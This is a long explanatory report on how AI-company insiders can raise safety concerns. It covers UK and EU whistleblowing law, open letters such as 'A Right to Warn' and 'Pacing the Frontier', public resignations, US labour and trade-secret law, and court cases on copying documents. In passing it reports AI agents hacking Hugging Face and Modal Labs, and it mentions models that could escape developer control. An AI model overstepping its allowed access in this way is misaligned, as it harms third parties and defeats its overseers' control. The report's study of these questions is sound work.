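Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects "workers", who include employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. It generally does not protect shareholders, outside directors or people who run their own businesses.

A *qualifying disclosure* is information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include a crime, a failure to comply with a legal obligation, danger to any individual's health or safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these. Danger to even one person is enough, and because danger is listed separately, the worker doesn't need to find a breach of law. The poisoning risk would therefore count.

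British law is less clear about unlikely catastrophes. The Act covers harm that has happened, is happening or is "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster couldn't meet that standard if the disaster itself had to be likely. But it is enough under the Act that someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, and a 5% chance of death endangers people even if they will probably survive. The researcher should therefore describe the risk that people already face, or will face after the release, rather than rest the report on a prediction that they will die.

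The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that contract terms preventing a protected disclosure are void and that workers don't have to act in good faith. A bad motive can still reduce a worker's compensation by up to a quarter.

The further a disclosure goes from the company, the more the worker has to show:

| Recipient | Conditions beyond a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|
| A lawyer, for legal advice | None |
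| The employer | None |
| A prescribed body, usually a regulator | A reasonable belief that the information and any allegations are substantially true and that the matter is within the body's remit |
| The press or anyone else | A reasonable belief that the information and allegations are substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and a reasonable decision to disclose. The worker must also have told the employer or a prescribed body already, reasonably expect retaliation for doing so, or reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence where no prescribed body exists |
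| The press or anyone else, about an exceptionally serious failure | The same belief, motive and reasonableness, but no need for an earlier report or fear of retaliation |

An insider who goes public can't be sure of the protection in the last row, although it seems well suited to AI catastrophes. The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, says the law doesn't define "exceptionally serious", and a tribunal decides only afterwards whether a concern qualifies.

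The "substantially true" test applies to every allegation workers make, which is another reason for them to separate what they saw from what they inferred.

### Britain's missing recipient

Britain's official list of prescribed people and bodies states the remit of each, and a worker has to choose one whose remit covers the concern. The Information Commissioner suits a misuse of personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority suits misleading statements to investors in Britain. The Health and Safety Executive deals with some dangers that work activities create for the public, so a lawyer might argue that its remit covers a dangerous model. None of the three is an obvious recipient for a report that a model can help someone make a bioweapon or can escape its developer's control.

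Members of Parliament joined the list in 2014, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Prescribed persons annual reporting requirement on whistleblowing* (2014). But they can receive only reports on matters that another entry on the list covers, so they don't fill the gap.

The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to assess a test result, but it is not a regulator. Unless the list names the institute, a report to it must meet the same conditions as a report to a newspaper. An insider who has already told the employer can often meet those conditions. Tribunals consider who received the information when they decide whether disclosing it was reasonable, and a confidential report to government testers is much easier to defend than publication.

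Even a worker who meets every condition may find the law hard to enforce. Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review* cites a government-commissioned study that found that only about 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed at tribunal, and that legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. The success rate doesn't show how many claimants settled, so it probably makes the law look weaker than it is.

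### The reforms Britain is considering

The British government opened a consultation on whistleblowing on October 12, 2026, and will accept responses until January 8, 2027. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government is asking whether the existing kinds of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks. The government is also considering whether to drop the "substantially true" test for reports to prescribed bodies, protect more groups of people, and require employers with at least 50 employees to have reporting procedures and follow up on disclosures. It expects to respond in 2027 and has set no date for any change.

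Dropping the "substantially true" test would help AI insiders whose evidence is still uncertain. A new category for AI would help less, since health and safety already covers most dangers to people. Prescribing a body that understands frontier models and can get access to them would be more useful.

Parliament has already made some smaller changes. Since April 2026, workers have been able to report sexual harassment as a separate category, and since October, most people have had six months instead of three to bring a tribunal claim.

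### An engineer in Dublin and an engineer in London

Suppose a Californian developer sells a model in the EU and tells the AI Office that it has tested the model properly. Two of its engineers, one in Dublin and one in London, know that the company tested a weakened version. Both agreed in their contracts that California law would apply.

That choice of law doesn't remove the engineers' local protection. Irish and British rules both let an employer and employee choose a foreign law, but the employee keeps the mandatory protections of the country where they usually work. Both engineers can also normally bring a claim at home. California's whistleblower laws probably don't protect someone who works entirely abroad.

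The engineer in Dublin can report directly to the AI Office, which is the right authority because it enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act also covers failures to comply with almost any legal obligation, so the engineer doesn't have to rely only on Article 87. Unlike the Directive, the Irish act also covers dangers to health or safety even when no law is broken. The AI Office would be the wrong recipient for a report of that kind, but the engineer could go to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who finds a suitable authority when there is no obvious one, a service Britain lacks.

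The engineer in London can also use the AI Office's tool, which requires a professional connection to the provider but not an address in the EU. British law counts a breach of foreign law as wrongdoing, but the AI Office is not a British prescribed body, so the engineer has to meet the conditions for telling "anyone else". The safest course is to tell the employer first and keep a copy of the report. If the engineer's contract is with a London subsidiary and the American parent ran the test, telling the parent also counts, because the problem is mainly the parent's conduct.

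Neither engineer can be sure what would happen to their equity. The American parent usually grants the shares, under a plan governed by American law, but the local subsidiary is the employer, and a tribunal can most easily order it to pay. The tribunal might award compensation for lost shares, but it could find it much harder to make the parent restore them. Both engineers should show the share plan to an employment lawyer before they report anything.

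## Open letters, public statements and resignation

The engineers in Dublin and London had a false statement to report, but many AI insiders have only a conviction that their company is moving too fast, and authorities can rarely act on that. These insiders can state their concern publicly, alone or with colleagues, or they can resign.

The economist Albert Hirschman compared such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organization that is getting worse can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Exit hurts the organization, but its managers learn little from it about what went wrong. They learn more from voice but can ignore it, so voice works best when they believe the critics might leave. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work but can also keep them there long after it has failed.

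Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so an organization can lose the critics it most needs. He also saw that leaving doesn't always let people escape the harm. A customer who stops using a bad railway escapes its late trains, but a researcher who leaves OpenAI is still affected by its models. This gives insiders a reason to resign in protest and keep campaigning from outside. They may also stay to prevent something worse, but Hirschman warned that this reason for staying gets stronger as the organization gets more dangerous. He was thinking partly of officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the US government.

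| Path | In Hirschman's terms | Pressure on the company | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism by serving staff | Voice | It has to answer people whose work it needs | A current, first-hand view |
| Collective letter | Voice, sometimes with a threat of exit | It may lose many people at once | How widely staff share a view, usually in vague terms |
| Quiet resignation | Exit | It loses one person's work | Almost nothing |
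| Resignation with reasons | Exit followed by voice | It loses the work and has to answer the criticism | The leaver's reasons, based on knowledge that goes out of date |

The 2023 letter that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI was powerful because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and had jobs available elsewhere.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. On May 11 he added that he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have forbidden him to criticize the company. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 to $2 million. He wanted to stay free to criticize OpenAI, though he wasn't yet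 sure what he would say.

The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so they couldn't warn the next person asked to sign. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017. Kokotajlo could talk about the agreement because he hadn't signed it, although he still had to honor the confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman promised the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. He apologized and said he hadn't known that the agreements allowed it, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. In a memo to past and present staff, OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement. It also promised to release former employees from them, unless the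 company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements were stopping them from warning the public about risks including human extinction, and they asked AI companies to accept four principles. The table shows the progress on each principle.

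| Demand | What has changed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no threats to vested equity | OpenAI says it has removed the terms and will not cancel vested equity; Anthropic has dropped similar terms | Public confirmation that everyone who signed is free to speak |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI had opened a hotline in April 2024, before the letter; SB 53 now requires an anonymous internal channel | A required route to an independent expert body |
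| A culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Some serving staff now criticize their employers openly | Any rule that secures this |
| No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Very little | General protection in American law for telling the public |

The change to equity is the firmest, because OpenAI committed to it in writing to everyone affected. The release from past agreements is harder to verify. AIWI found five former employees who say OpenAI released them, while one estimate is that more than 500 people may have signed. Lawfare, a legal publication that AIWI quotes, pointed out that OpenAI's promises didn't change the law that had let it propose such terms, so another developer could propose them too. In the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 index, only Anthropic got full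 marks for stating that its agreements can't prevent safety whistleblowing, while Meta and xAI scored zero.

OpenAI conceded on equity before the letter appeared, so most of the credit for that concession belongs to Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's report. The letter had more influence on lawmakers. The expert group whose report shaped SB 53 referred to it, and AIWI credits the episode, including the complaint to the SEC that July, with influencing Grassley's federal bill. That influence is plausible, though an earlier California bill, SB 1047, already had whistleblower provisions.

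Signing by name does not seem to have ended anyone's career in AI safety. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center. But these signatories were unusually employable, and most had already left the companies they were criticizing.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and said its agents had also hacked Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow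 down yet.

Reported signature counts differ because people kept adding their names. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the count for the first evening, July 28. The letter's site showed 1,171 on July 29, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 the same day. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by August 2, which is consistent with Fortune's "more than 1,300" in September.

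Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a breakdown of 1,095 early signatures. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are a poor measure of how many people disagreed, because the letter had been public for less than a day and the headcounts include people who do no research.

Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Staff and management were telling the government that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, so the signers were not defying their managers. In Hirschman's terms, they were using voice to address the race between companies, which nobody can escape by changing jobs.

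More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a riskier letter in February, backing Anthropic's limits on using AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous warfare. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time, so the signers were pressing their own employers on a pending business decision.

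Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, considers the July letter too soft. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was small or very large, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz replies that the mild wording let people sign even if they doubted that the time to slow down had come. The wording probably did attract more signatures, but it also let companies endorse the letter without changing what they were doing.

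Any change in conduct is hard to trace to the letter. Altman said OpenAI paused training because of the Hugging Face breach. On August 28 the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed him, but Amodei had signed the letter himself and needed little persuading. The Denver radio station 630 KHOW reported that President Trump resisted such calls and stressed American leadership in AI.

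John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed for the more modest purpose of making it common knowledge that companies may need a way to coordinate. The letter achieved that, and an employee who worries about the speed of AI research can now point to their own chief executive's signature.

### Four public resignations in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril" but didn't specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with a New York Times essay that criticized its plans for advertising. Sharma's letter was harder to answer than Hitzig's essay because it gave Anthropic no particular decision to defend or reverse. Neither resignation is known to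 have changed what the companies did.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, he wrote in a thread that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first." *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the thread at 169 million views within five days. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's similar warning got when he left OpenAI in May 2024.

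*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference to timing. By September most Americans opposed having a data center built nearby, so a warning about AI companies reached an audience that already distrusted them. Lichtenberg also describes "availability cascades," in which people start to find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

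His colleagues' replies are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier resignations had not drawn such open agreement from insiders.

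Hubinger and Marks had current access, and their employer was preparing to list its shares, so they had reasons to stay quiet. Their replies establish fairly well what many of Anthropic's safety staff believe and that the company had no finished plan, but can't establish that the 10% estimate is accurate. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Newport's challenge is fair, because someone who gives such an estimate needs a very good reason to keep working at the company.

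Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Coxon had not embarrassed the company by exposing anything it was denying. He had more effect on politicians than on Anthropic. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," and a British member of Parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

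David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, offered a clearer remedy. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to ifeng's Chinese-language article *A Resignation Letter from an OpenAI Veteran* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing problems it finds after release. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems get more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster.

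Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. The company didn't attribute any of these measures to Robinson. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before his essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused that decision.

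Of all these cases, only the dispute over exit agreements clearly made a company change its practice. Kokotajlo and Piper pointed to specific clauses that OpenAI could delete in a day with little loss, and the company needed to keep the trust of its staff and recruits. The 2026 critics mostly wanted companies to slow down, which is expensive and may only help a rival. An insider who goes public should therefore include at least one demand that the company could meet on its own, such as publishing a test result or naming who can stop a launch.

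### What a critic can say without breaching confidentiality

A confidentiality agreement usually still applies after someone leaves the company, but it doesn't cover everything they know or think. Current and former employees can generally discuss published safety frameworks, incidents the company has disclosed, court testimony, and their own views and reasons for leaving. Robinson could use the Hugging Face breach as an example because OpenAI had announced it.

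Insiders who speak publicly can't safely reveal unreleased test results, planned release dates, model designs or colleagues' private messages. "The new model failed its containment test" reveals a secret even without a score, and confirming a rumor to a reporter can reveal one too. "I don't trust this company to delay a launch when tests go badly" is much safer, but it is still risky if readers take it to mean that a particular launch went ahead after a failed test. In American defamation law, an opinion can lead to liability if it implies a false fact. The writer can reduce that risk by stating the public facts behind the opinion.

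A non-disparagement agreement may also forbid signers from voicing critical opinions. People who left OpenAI before mid-2024 should find their written release from any such agreement, or ask for one, before relying on the company's general announcement.

Anthropic's stock market listing adds another risk. An employee who sells shares while knowing something important that investors don't may be guilty of insider trading, and a dramatic resignation soon afterwards would lead people to question the sale. It is best to have a lawyer check both the statement and any planned sale.

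Current employees often add, as Marks did, that they are writing in a personal capacity. The disclaimer makes clear that the post isn't the company's position, but it doesn't prevent the company from firing the employee.

### When labor law protects staff who speak together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States, with or without a union, when they act together to improve their pay or working conditions. This protection can cover as few as two colleagues, or one person who speaks for others or tries to organize them. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the protection can also cover appeals to lawmakers and the public about employees' interests.

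For AI staff, the main obstacle to protection under the National Labor Relations Act is the subject of their letters. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. It reasoned that they were concerned about the residents and not about their own working conditions. By the same reasoning, the act would probably not protect employees who sign a letter warning that a model endangers the public, however many sign it.

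A letter about how the company treats staff who raise concerns has a much better chance of being protected. Threats to vested equity are about pay, and rules on retaliation and criticism are terms of employment. The current employees who signed *A Right to Warn* could therefore have made a reasonable case for protection, while the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have had a weak one if their employers had objected.

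Staff can also lose protection by attacking the product too harshly. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' food. The franchise fired several of them, and in 2017 a federal appeals court let the dismissals stand. AI staff who want to rely on this law should connect the danger to their working conditions in their statement. For example, they could explain that testers have three days for work that takes three weeks, and ask for more time and for protection for testers who refuse to sign off.

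The act excludes independent contractors, managers and supervisors, and many people who use their own judgment to assign work or discipline others count as supervisors. Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, so the act might not cover them.

US labor law may also limit exit agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer can break the law just by offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. OpenAI's old agreements look vulnerable under that decision. But new presidents appoint new board members, who often reverse their predecessors' decisions, so this one may not last.

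California separately gives employees some protection by forbidding employers to control their political activities through threats of dismissal. Its courts have interpreted political activity to include campaigning for a cause. Signing a petition to the federal government plausibly counts, but a post attacking the employer is less certain to count.

### Staying or leaving

Employees who stay can see the next test result and argue about it before the launch. What former employees know goes out of date quickly at companies that produce new models every few weeks. Some current employees also have formal power. For example, the people who held back GPT-6.1 Astra could do so because they still worked at OpenAI.

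The departures from OpenAI in 2024 show how resignations can weaken a company's safety work. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Lawfare reports that the team dissolved almost as soon as its leaders, Leike and Sutskever, resigned. Fortune (2024) cites Kokotajlo's estimate that of about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI, only about 16 remained by that August. He thought those who left had given up individually, without coordinating. This is the pattern Hirschman described, in which the most concerned members leave first. But the company's neglect of safety work also helped cause the departures. Leike said his team had been struggling to get computing power, so staying might have achieved little.

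Whether a safety researcher does more good by resigning publicly or by staying depends heavily on who takes over the job. Suppose the researcher has a 10% chance each year of getting a serious problem fixed, a replacement would have a 6% chance, and the researcher would otherwise stay for three more years. Leaving then means 3 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.12 fewer expected fixes, or 0.30 fewer if the company leaves the post empty. On these invented numbers, a public resignation makes up for this loss only if it has at least a 12% chance of getting an equally serious problem fixed, or 30% if nobody takes over.

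The tradeoffs of resigning are different for someone who makes models more capable. Coxon did pretraining research, so he gave up less influence over safety by leaving than Robinson did. His departure removed no safety check and may have slowed the company very slightly.

But working at a company can distort a person's judgment of it. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left quietly in about August 2026 and had hundreds of conversations with people at other developers, in AI safety and in the media. Three months later, Zarkesh wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the doubts behind the departure had grown much stronger. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's staff and leaders sincerely want to do good, and thinks this is part of the problem, because if they expect their company to behave better than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to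 keep it ahead. They can then use that reason to justify repeated compromises on safety.

Employees can stay silent year after year to protect their influence, like evaluators who never publish for fear of losing access. Hirschman's warning about growing reasons to stay fits this pattern closely. Davis's idea of complicity adds a moral reason to leave, since the employees' work may be helping the company do wrong in the meantime.

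Leaving also frees people to speak at length, advise lawmakers and criticize their former employer without a manager's approval. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to the Senate that September. A resignation can be more convincing than a post from a current employee, because the person has given up a job.

How much money employees could lose by resigning or speaking out depends on their equity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months and that Coxon left after four. He therefore had no Anthropic shares to protect, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Most employees are under pressure even if no one threatens them, because they know that leaving now means losing whatever would have vested later, and that a damaging statement could lower the value of what they keep.

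After Robinson's essay, some online critics demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. The critics suspected that people act on their principles only once they are rich. Disclosure is a good idea, because it lets readers judge how much money someone gave up by resigning and whether they might profit from it. But a person's wealth doesn't count against Robinson's claim that trial and error guarantees failures. People who no longer need the salary may simply be the first who can afford to make that claim publicly.

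For safety staff who still get real answers to their concerns, staying and speaking publicly is often better than resigning, and Hubinger and Marks show that this is possible at Anthropic. The danger is staying after the answers stop. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model that failed a required test, and giving the note to someone who will hold them to it.

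Quiet resignation is the hardest option to defend for someone who leaves over safety, because the company loses a critic and nobody outside learns why. It makes sense if the silence is temporary, as it turned out to be for Zarkesh, or if the person can't explain their reasons without revealing secrets. In the second case, they can still report to an authority.

It is usually better to file an internal or official report before resigning, while the insider can still answer questions about the evidence and clearly counts as an employee under California's statutes. Employees normally don't have to sign a new agreement to resign, and anyone offered one should show it to a lawyer before deciding whether to sign. Departing employees should leave company documents behind, because copying them can turn a lawful resignation into a leak.

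## Leaks, copied documents and sabotage

Journalists use "leaker" both for a researcher who anonymously tells a reporter that the safety team is worried and for someone who posts a company's model online. American law treats these acts very differently and has separate rules for employees who copy documents to show a lawyer or regulator. The table gives the usual legal position for an insider at a private company. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

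| Act | Contract | Trade secret law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking anonymously to a reporter | A breach if it reveals non-public information; often breaks the company's media policy too | Matters only if the insider reveals an actual trade secret | Rarely a crime |
| Giving a reporter documents | Nearly always a breach | The company can sue if the documents contain trade secrets | Depends on how the insider got them and why |
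| Copying documents for a regulator or lawyer | Often a breach on paper, but courts may refuse to enforce the agreement | Immunity for confidential reports of a suspected breach of law | Rarely a crime if the insider had permission to open the files |
| Publishing model weights or dangerous technical detail | A breach | The company can sue, possibly for enormous damages | A serious risk of prosecution |
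| Sabotage | A breach, with liability for the damage | Seldom relevant unless the insider also takes something | Usually a crime |

A company can win a contract claim against an insider who revealed no trade secret. Gottfried, Sutherland and Bombard describe a 2015 appeal in which a medical device company could recover on such a claim against a former salesman. A memo about a rushed launch may be confidential even if it has no commercial value. OpenAI allows raising concerns but forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

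Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, trade secret theft is a federal crime only if the person intends the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years. A tester who gives a newspaper a memo to warn the public usually lacks this intent, but one who takes it to a competitor may have it.

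Computer crime law depends more on whether someone had permission to access the files. In the Sixth Circuit's *Royal Truck & Trailer Sales v. Kraft* (2020), two employees sent confidential files to their personal email accounts before joining a competitor. AIPLA's *Employees' Access to Files Thwarts Claim Under Anti-Hacking Law* (2020) explains that they did not break the federal anti-hacking law, because they had permission to access the files. The Supreme Court read the law similarly in 2021. Someone who breaks into a restricted folder can't use permission as a defense.

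### The trade secret immunity and its limits

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from federal and state trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court document filed under seal, which keeps it from the public. The immunity covers contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and they can't collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to tell.

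The law professor Peter Menell explains the reasoning in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Officials and lawyers already have to keep secrets, so telling them does the company little commercial harm. Congress also wanted to spare whistleblowers the cost of a lawsuit, because the prospect of being sued could deter them from reporting even if they would win.

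In the first reported case on the immunity, the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, a director who had taken boxes of documents from its offices after hours and given them to his lawyer. The immunity didn't get the trade secret claims dismissed, because nobody yet knew what the documents contained or what Loftus would do with them. The judge also ordered him to hand the documents to the court and destroy any copies. Menell thinks the judge should have required Unum to produce concrete evidence of an improper purpose. That fits the law's aim better, but a company can hardly have such evidence before it knows what the employee took.

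In 2018, a judge dismissed the drug company Lannett's trade secret claim against a former employee who had given her lawyers more than 22,000 pages. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) attributes the difference from Loftus's case partly to timing. She had already sued Lannett for discrimination, so the judge could see which laws she thought it had broken, while Loftus had filed nothing. In another case, described in Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update*, the judge focused on the company's allegation that much of what the employee took was unrelated to any violation. An insider who gives documents to a lawyer should therefore be able to say which law they concern.

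This is why the immunity may not help when a danger is lawful. If the company has broken no law, the California researcher whose model could help someone poison 40 people can't give the attorney general the test log "solely" to report a suspected violation. But if the researcher suspects that the company lied about the test, the immunity should cover a confidential report of the lie, with the log as evidence.

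The immunity also applies only to trade secret claims. A company can still sue for breach of contract or for taking its property, and the statute expressly does not excuse accessing the material unlawfully.

The statute also does not cover disclosures to the press, because a reporter is neither an official nor a lawyer, and publication is not confidential. It does allow people to reach an official "indirectly," so an insider might argue that a newspaper article informs the government. Two Boeing auditors tried a similar argument under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They had complained to managers about the company's audits of its computer controls, and later gave a reporter internal emails and other documents. Boeing fired them. In *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected their argument as "boundless," since almost any disclosure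 to anyone might eventually reach an official.

The court contrasted the Boeing auditors with federal employees, whose whistleblower law protects "any disclosure" of certain wrongdoing or dangers unless a law or executive order requires secrecy. That law helped Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, win back her job. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect the auditors' disclosures to the press, though it would have covered the same disclosures to Congress. European and British law protects some disclosures to the press.

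### How courts judge employees who copy documents

In 2015 Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, reported suspected wrongdoing to the SEC and the bank's main regulator. He also emailed files to himself, downloaded others, and sent his mother a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers for safekeeping. He sued the bank for retaliation that October, the New York Times covered the lawsuit the next day, and the share price fell 30%. The bank countersued within days.

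In the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2017), the judge considered each act separately:

- **Reporting to regulators:** the bank couldn't enforce its confidentiality agreement against this.
- **Copying files:** a jury had to decide whether he reasonably needed them to support his allegations.
- **Sending files to his mother:** this depended on whether he was protecting relevant information that he reasonably feared the bank would destroy.
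- **Giving information to the press:** none of the whistleblower laws he cited would protect this, but the bank hadn't shown that he did it.
- **Including information in his public lawsuit:** he could reveal what he reasonably needed to make his case.

The judge recognized that whistleblowers often need documents to be believed. Other courts have worried that accepting this reason would let employees take anything, and one refused to let them "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents." Courts look mainly at whether the documents were relevant, how many the employee took and how the employee got access to them.

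Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes, or tens of thousands of pages, from the defense contractor General Dynamics after looking only at the file names. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her because she had taken so much without checking that it was relevant. It held that even if whistleblowers could sometimes breach a confidentiality agreement, they couldn't do so on this scale. Erhart, by contrast, said he had linked each document to a particular allegation and had opened it in the course of his normal work.

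Employment discrimination cases show why it matters how an employee gets access to documents. A man who searched his supervisor's desk at night, copied a confidential list of planned layoffs and showed it to a colleague lost his legal protection. Another man found evidence on his assigned work computer and gave it only to his lawyer, and an appeals court let his claim continue.

The Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008) combined such considerations into six factors: how the employee got the documents, who received them, what they contained, why the employee handed them over, what the company's privacy policy covered, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy. Kathleen Niswander had given customers' insurance files to her lawyers, mainly to help her remember how her supervisor had treated her. She lost, partly because she could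 have written notes instead.

A tester who keeps the log of one suspicious test and the email approving the release resembles Erhart, while one who downloads the whole evaluation folder to sort through later resembles Cafasso. The folder may also contain working instructions for an attack. Often the insider doesn't need to copy anything. If an agency can demand documents, the insider can give it the title and date of the relevant one.

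Even careful copying can lead to years of litigation. In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million and rejected all six of the bank's counterclaims, according to the press release *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022). The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), almost ten years after he went to the regulators. Konnath's *Axos Wants Justices To Undo Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Win* (2025) reports that the bank then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the award.

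Meanwhile, the bank's chief executive had sued Erhart personally over private financial documents. The jury awarded the executive only $1,502, but the trial court added more than $1.3 million in legal fees (Oncidi, 2024, *Garrabrants v. Erhart*). An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2023 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. An insider should therefore avoid copying other people's personal information wherever possible, even when it is in the same file as the evidence.

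### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook who worked on political misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network before she left in May 2021. They included research on how Instagram affected teenagers and documents about a program that exempted some famous users from normal rule enforcement. Many employees could read this material, so she didn't have to break into any systems.

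Haugen met Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal in December 2020, while she still worked at Facebook, and gave him documents. She later got lawyers from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid. The Journal began publishing its articles in September 2021, and around the same time her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. They also gave Congress redacted copies of the documents. Haugen revealed her name on television on October 3 and testified to the Senate two days later. That month a group of other news organizations obtained the redacted copies and published their own stories.

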